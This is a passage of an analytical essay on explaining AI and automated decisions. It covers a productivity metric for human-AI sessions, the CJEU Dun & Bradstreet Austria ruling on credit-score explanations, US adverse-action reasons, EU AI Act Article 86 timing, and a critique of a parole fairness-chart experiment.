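The AI was a version of DeepSeek. The paper says in one place that the AI's replies were partly scripted and in another that they were fully scripted. A script ensures that everyone meets the same misunderstanding, but it also limits the chatbot's ability to respond to whatever the person asks, which is much of what makes a chatbot useful for repair. Another of the vague messages, "You should know what I mean", sounds more like an impatient colleague than a chatbot.

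Omissions may have been easy to spot in this experiment because participants knew their own plans and could see which part the partner had ignored. But if the explanation from Marta's software had left out night-time pressure, she could not have noticed, because she didn't yet know that it mattered.

### Weighing effort against results

A repair can be worth its cost if it leads to a better result. Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, propose a way to count both. They measure the cost of a session by its text:

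C = user's tokens + 0.5 × AI's tokens

The AI's tokens count for half because reading is usually faster than writing. Someone who writes 200 tokens and receives 2,000 has a cost of 1,200. Repairs need no separate entry, since every extra question, answer and correction adds tokens. The productivity of a session is then

P = z(Q) − z(C)

where Q is the quality of the result and z is the number of standard deviations above or below the average for that task. A travel plan that is one standard deviation better than average and costs half a standard deviation less than average scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. A language model graded quality with a list of criteria for each task, and its grades agreed fairly well with those of two of the researchers.

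Imai and colleagues applied this to people working with AI on travel plans, data tables, summaries of earlier research, and charts. Travel plans with the same top rating had costs ranging from 854 to 60,324, a roughly 70-fold difference that could not be seen from the finished plans alone.

The amount of interaction correlated positively with quality for research summaries (0.55) and travel plans (0.27), but negatively for data tables (−0.13) and charts (−0.48). A person with a confused idea for a chart may both need more messages and end up with a worse chart, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that talking less would improve the chart.

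People's ratings did not reliably reflect how much effort they had spent. At the same level of quality, people who had put more effort into making a chart were more confident in it (a correlation of 0.41). In the other three tasks, people were less satisfied when the session had taken more effort (−0.24). A company that asked its users about confidence could therefore draw the opposite conclusion from one that asked about satisfaction.

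The researchers then compared the most productive quarter of sessions with the least productive quarter.

| Average per session | Most productive | Least productive |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs by the user | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| Clarifications by the user | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| Probing questions by the AI | 1.81 | 1.81 |

Imai and colleagues conclude that the AI does more of the clarifying in productive sessions. But the productivity score includes cost, so the least productive sessions tend to be long, which leaves room for more repairs. The AI asked the same number of probing questions in the most and least productive sessions. These questions made up 44% of its turns in the most productive sessions and 27% in the least productive, mainly because the productive sessions had fewer turns.

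It may still help if the AI asks its questions early, as Imai and colleagues recommend. Tom's question about the red tile was useful because he asked it before putting anything down. To test this, researchers could randomly assign people to an AI that asks at the start or one that begins work immediately, then compare the effort required and the quality of the results.

Token counts also leave out work that people do without typing, such as rereading a reply or checking it against another source. The Java students' slower reactions suggest that people may not notice all of this effort. A misunderstanding that nobody notices adds no tokens. If Marta had asked a chatbot about Harbour Road, misread its answer and dug in Mill Street, the conversation would have used few tokens. The quality score would record her mistake only if it covered what she did with the answer as well as how good the answer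 was.

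## A refused phone contract: what the law counts as an adequate explanation

Unlike a chatbot user, who can ask again if they don't understand an answer, someone turned down by a scoring system usually can't question it and may need a court order to learn the reasons.

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a contract worth €10 a month to a woman known in court papers as CK. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had rated her as not creditworthy. Her attempt to find out why led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on what an explanation of such an assessment must contain.

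### How the case reached the Court

Austria's data protection authority ordered D&B to explain the assessment. D&B challenged the order, arguing that its method was a trade secret. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the company had broken the law, because it had told CK little beyond her score and the fact that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, declined to do so because it considered D&B's explanation sufficient, although the company had added nothing to it since losing in court.

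CK sued again. The information D&B had given her showed a very good credit rating, yet the operator had refused her as someone who couldn't afford €10 a month. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, Richard de la Tour's (2024) opinion advising the Court, calls this a "manifest contradiction". The explanation was easy enough to read, but it apparently did not describe the assessment that had counted against her.

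The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what D&B had to disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. D&B would also have to show how the same rule had scored at least 25 comparable people, so that CK could check the information. Disclosing other people's scores raised a privacy problem, and the Vienna court asked the CJEU for guidance.

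### What the company has to explain

The case turned on three provisions of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law:

- Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where a contract or the person's consent makes such a decision lawful, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.
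- Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions.
- Article 12(1) requires that information to be concise, intelligible and in plain language.

The phone operator, not D&B, had refused the contract. But in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court had held that producing a score counts as an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it. Otherwise the operator and D&B could each have said that the other made the decision.

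The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. They must be able to understand which data the company used, and the complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company from explaining it. An adequate explanation must therefore be faithful and understandable. Its main purpose is to help people contest the decision.

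A company can't meet this standard just by handing over a complex formula or describing every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The expert had taken almost the opposite view, that CK needed the formula and its values to understand and challenge her score. The disagreement is partly about who will read the explanation. A statistician hired by CK would need the formula to check D&B's account, but most customers couldn't use it.

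Richard de la Tour had proposed that companies need not disclose the algorithm but must give customers enough information to verify that the stated method had produced the result. The court did not adopt that condition. It noted that people can check their personal data under another part of Article 15. That helps if the agency has the wrong address, but not if it misdescribes its method. This seems a real weakness, because the explanation in CK's dispute didn't fit the decision.

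For credit profiles, the Court said that the Vienna court "could" find it sufficient to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on a consumer-law blog, presents this possibility as a requirement.

A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot exclude trade secrets from disclosure as a rule, as Austria's did. This only partly addresses secrecy, the first of Burrell's sources of opacity, because customers still have no direct right to see how an agency weights their data, as the blog points out. In March, Austria's data protection authority wrote to the trade association for financial service providers about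 the ruling (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025).

### A refusal explained in three ways

Suppose a phone company refuses a contract to Jonas because he scored below 460. The agency's formula is

score = 350 + 2m + 0.06y − 50p

where m is the number of months at his address, y is his monthly income in euros and p is the number of late payments on his file. Jonas moved 8 months ago, earns €2,100 and has one late payment, so his score is 350 + 16 + 126 − 50 = 442. The late payment actually belongs to another customer with the same name.

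If the formula had only three inputs, Jonas could work through it and find the mistake, but he probably couldn't if it had three hundred that affected one another. The company could instead tell him that it considers time at address, income and payment history. That would be true and easy to read, but every applicant would get the same list, so it wouldn't tell Jonas why the company had refused him.

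The third possibility is to tell him what would have changed the result.

| Change | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nine more months at his address | 460 | Accepted |
| €300 more income a month | 460 | Accepted |
| No late payment | 492 | Accepted |
| €300 more income, but a new address | 444 | Refused |

The first three rows are all accurate, but Jonas would act differently depending on which one the company mentions. He will wait nine months if it mentions only his address, but he can dispute the late payment today if it mentions that. Choosing the smallest change doesn't settle which one to mention, because there is no obvious way to compare nine months with €300. The last row shows that the statement about income is true only if everything else stays the same. If Jonas takes a better-paid job in another town, he loses his 16 points for time at his address and the company refuses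 him again.

To argue that time at an address is a poor measure of whether someone pays their bills, he would need to know how much it counts and what evidence supports using it, much as a physician needed to know the reason behind MYCIN's tetracycline rule. None of these statements includes that information.

### The American list of reasons

Lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, whether a person or a computer made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the reasons must be specific and the main ones the lender relied on. Telling applicants that they failed to reach the required score is not enough. The official commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone.

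The commentary also suggests ways to choose the reasons, such as comparing the applicant with people who only just passed and picking the factors on which the applicant fell furthest behind. Suppose people who just pass average 60 points for time at their address, 90 for income and −40 for late payments. Jonas has 16, 126 and −50, so he is 44 points behind on time at address and 10 behind on late payments. His notice would list time at address before late payments.

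This is a contrastive explanation in Miller's sense, with a borderline applicant as the foil. It is better than a statement about his address alone because it mentions the late payment. But Jonas wouldn't learn from it that correcting this one entry would get him the contract, and he might reasonably concentrate on the first reason listed.

### Article 86 and its uncertain start

The GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so it may not help if an employee considers the score before refusing. The EU AI Act's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, Article 86, also covers decisions in which a person makes the final choice, as long as the organisation bases the decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. People can ask the organisation to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant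 effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness counts as high-risk, according to Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's federation.

It is less clear when people can start using this right. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Act became generally applicable. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, left Article 86 unchanged but postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules for classifying systems like credit scoring as high-risk. A customer could argue that Article 86 already applies because the list of systems it refers to, in an annex, already exists. A lender could reply that no system on the list is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply.

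The Act also exempts high-risk systems that were in service before the postponed date, unless their design changes significantly from that date on. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Read literally, these rules leave Article 86 with almost nothing to apply to before December 2027, and a lender that keeps its old scoring system might avoid it for longer.

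### Can people use these explanations?

A statement about changed data is short and plainly worded, so it suits the Court's standard. Experiments can test whether it helps people. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) asked 127 volunteers to predict the decisions of a simple system that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Some had been told what would have changed the system's earlier decisions, some had been told what caused them, and others had been given no explanation.

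People who were shown what would have changed the result predicted better than those given no explanation, but no better than those shown causes. They were still more satisfied with their explanations than those shown causes, and trusted them more. Both kinds of explanation were easier to understand when they concerned categories rather than quantities, so Jonas might learn more from hearing about the late payment than about the €300.

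Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, described automated decisions about things like loans and insurance to people and asked how just the decisions were. One style of explanation stated how much the applicant's data would have had to differ to change the outcome. The style of explanation affected people's judgments mainly when they could compare several styles, whereas an applicant normally sees only one.

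Neither experiment tests whether people can contest a decision, which is what the Court had in mind. Researchers could test this directly by planting an error like the one in Jonas's file in some applicants' files and counting how many applicants find it with each kind of explanation.

### Explanations for the official who decides

An official who uses a score needs help before deciding, unlike Jonas, who needs reasons after a refusal. One danger is that the official adopts a bias in the system. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested whether a warning about such bias would make parole decisions fairer.

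The researchers recruited 48 people in the United States, none of them parole experts. Half were Black and half white, with equal numbers of men and women. Each read profiles based on real criminal records from Florida and decided whether to grant parole. The researchers had altered the records so that race and sex were unrelated to criminal history or to whether the candidate later reoffended.

Participants made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart. The chart supposedly showed how strongly the AI was biased, against which racial group, and how much each piece of information contributed. No real AI was involved. The recommendations were right half the time, and a random-number generator produced the charts.

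The race gap below is the difference between a person's accuracy on Black candidates and on white candidates. The chance row is calculated for people who are right 60% of the time and have no bias.

| | Alone | With recommendation | With recommendation and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Average race gap (points) | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
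| Race gap expected by chance (points) | 27 | 19 | 14 |
| Usability rating out of 100 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions significantly fairer. But people made four times as many decisions with the chart as alone, which could explain the whole decline in the gap between groups. With eight decisions, an unbiased person might get three of the four Black candidates right and two of the four white ones, a gap of 25 points. Chance gaps like this shrink as the number of decisions grows. They didn't cancel out across people because the researchers measured only the size of each gap, not which group came out ahead. The researchers report that a simulation before the study found no significant effect of the unequal numbers. But the gaps expected from chance alone are so close to the results that the study can't show that the charts reduced bias.

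The other main result is also doubtful. On average, 45.3% of the candidates people denied parole when working alone had gone on to reoffend, compared with 62.8% when people had the chart. But half of all candidates reoffended and people working alone were right 60.2% of the time, so at least 55% of all the candidates they turned down must have reoffended. The 45.3% is an average of each person's percentage, and with only eight decisions each, someone who denied parole once or twice could easily have a percentage of zero.

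The chart did not significantly reduce how often people followed the recommendations (56.6% of the time with the chart, 58.9% without). They correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time, which is modest given that a video had just explained the chart. A fair test would give people the same number of decisions with and without the chart, and use a real model whose bias they could learn to correct.

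Officials can also learn about a system from its past mistakes. Barot describes an experiment by Mozannar and colleagues in which people practised on selected examples, including some confident answers from the system that were right and some that were wrong. Afterwards they were better at deciding when to leave a question to the system. Such training could help an official who handles hundreds of cases, but it would be little use to Jonas, who has only his own refusal to learn from.
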